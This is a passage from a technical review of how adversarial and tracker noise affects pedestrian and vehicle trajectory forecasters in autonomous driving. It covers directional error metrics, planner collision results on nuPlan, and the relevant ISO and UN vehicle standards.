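Displacement error treats all directions alike. If a pedestrian forecast is 1 m off along the pavement, the car can usually drive on, but 1 m off towards the road may be the difference between passing and braking. In their attacks on vehicle forecasters, Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the average deviation in a chosen direction,

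$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{p}_t - p_t)\cdot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is a vector of length 1 pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the vehicle's motion. On Apolloscape, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ had almost the same ADE under attack, 7.14 and 7.11 m. When the attack aimed to push the forecast left, the average deviation was 2.65 m for GRIP++ and 4.14 m for Trajectron++. For a car in the lane to the left, Trajectron++ was clearly the more dangerous of the two.

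A fixed threshold, such as the half lane (1.85 m) that Zhang and colleagues use, can also miss a dangerous change. In the false lane change that would have made a car brake at 12 m/s², the attack raised the average deviation to the left from 0.18 m to only 1.27 m. Training the forecaster to resist such attacks cut the deviation to 0.91 m and the required braking to 6 m/s², although the predicted path still crossed the car's path.

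The final position may not be the one that matters either. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) finds that when driving models plan a path for their own car, failures cluster in the middle of the path rather than at its ends. In simulated episodes that ended in a collision, the planned paths were closer to the human driver's path (median 1.2 m) than in completed episodes (2.0 m). These are plans rather than forecasts of other people, but timing matters for forecasts too. If the car passes the pedestrian after 2 s, the planner needs the box for 2 s, and the FBD at 4.8 s is irrelevant.

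Bouzidi and colleagues tested directly whether more accurate forecasts lead to better driving. They paired forecasters with two planners in 50 interactive scenes from the nuPlan driving recordings. One planner uses only the most probable future, and the other is the contingency planner. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort:

| Forecaster | Best-of-6 FDE | Collisions, single future | Collisions, contingency | Driving score, contingency |
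|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual future | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.95 m | 14% | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 2.20 m | 12% | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 2.31 m | 16% | 2% | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 2.47 m | 14% | 8% | 0.790 |
| Kinematic rules | 4.00 m | 18% | 4% | 0.748 |

Even with perfect forecasts, the single-future planner collided in 6 of the 50 scenes. The contingency planner reduced collisions for every forecaster, but the car drove 6 to 16% slower with the learned forecasters. MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, had a larger forecast error than MTR but a better driving score with the contingency planner. One collision changes a collision rate by two percentage points, so the differences between individual forecasters are weak evidence. The other road users also followed their recorded motion and did not react to the car.

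With the contingency planner, driving stayed about as good as with perfect forecasts up to an ADE of roughly 1.3 m. If that holds more widely, lowering a certified error from 1.0 to 0.8 m may help less than lowering a few large certified errors. Wang and colleagues note more generally that a better forecaster doesn't necessarily improve the whole system.

The stability of forecasts over time also mattered. Relative to speed, AutoBot's forecasts changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as MTR's, and AutoBot had one of the lowest scores with the single-future planner. Smoothing should reduce such jumps when small input changes cause them. But drawing fresh noise for every forecast adds some jitter, which a test on single tracks won't show.

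An evaluator can bound the worst-case rate of wrong decisions in the same way as the worst-case miss rate. Among recorded scenes in which the planner correctly drives on, the evaluator counts those where an attack finds noise that makes the planner brake needlessly, and those where the boxes show that noise can't do so. Repeating the count for scenes in which the pedestrian steps out gives a range for missed braking, which is the more dangerous error.

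### Standards and vehicle rules

The main standards treat robustness to input error as part of a wider safety argument. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that occur when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, test the vehicle's response, and show that the remaining risk meets criteria they have justified. Tracker noise that leads to a bad forecast falls within the standard's scope, but the standard sets no limit on forecast error and doesn't require a proven worst case. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this kind of reasoning to machine-learning components in road vehicles, including their data, safety requirements and supporting evidence. It also leaves the developer to decide how much error is acceptable.

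ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) comes closest to requiring a certificate. It explains how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks, such as limits on the output over a defined set of inputs. But it covers neural networks in general, so the user has to choose the inputs and the limit.

Vehicle regulations mostly test how the whole car behaves. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment exceeds the closing speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 s. A bad forecast doesn't exempt the system from this requirement, but the rule doesn't require a bound on the forecaster's error.

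None of these four documents requires a certified displacement error. A manufacturer can still use a certified error as evidence that tracker noise won't cause a particular hazard, if measurements show how often the tracker's error stays within R. Identity switches and missed detections need separate evidence.
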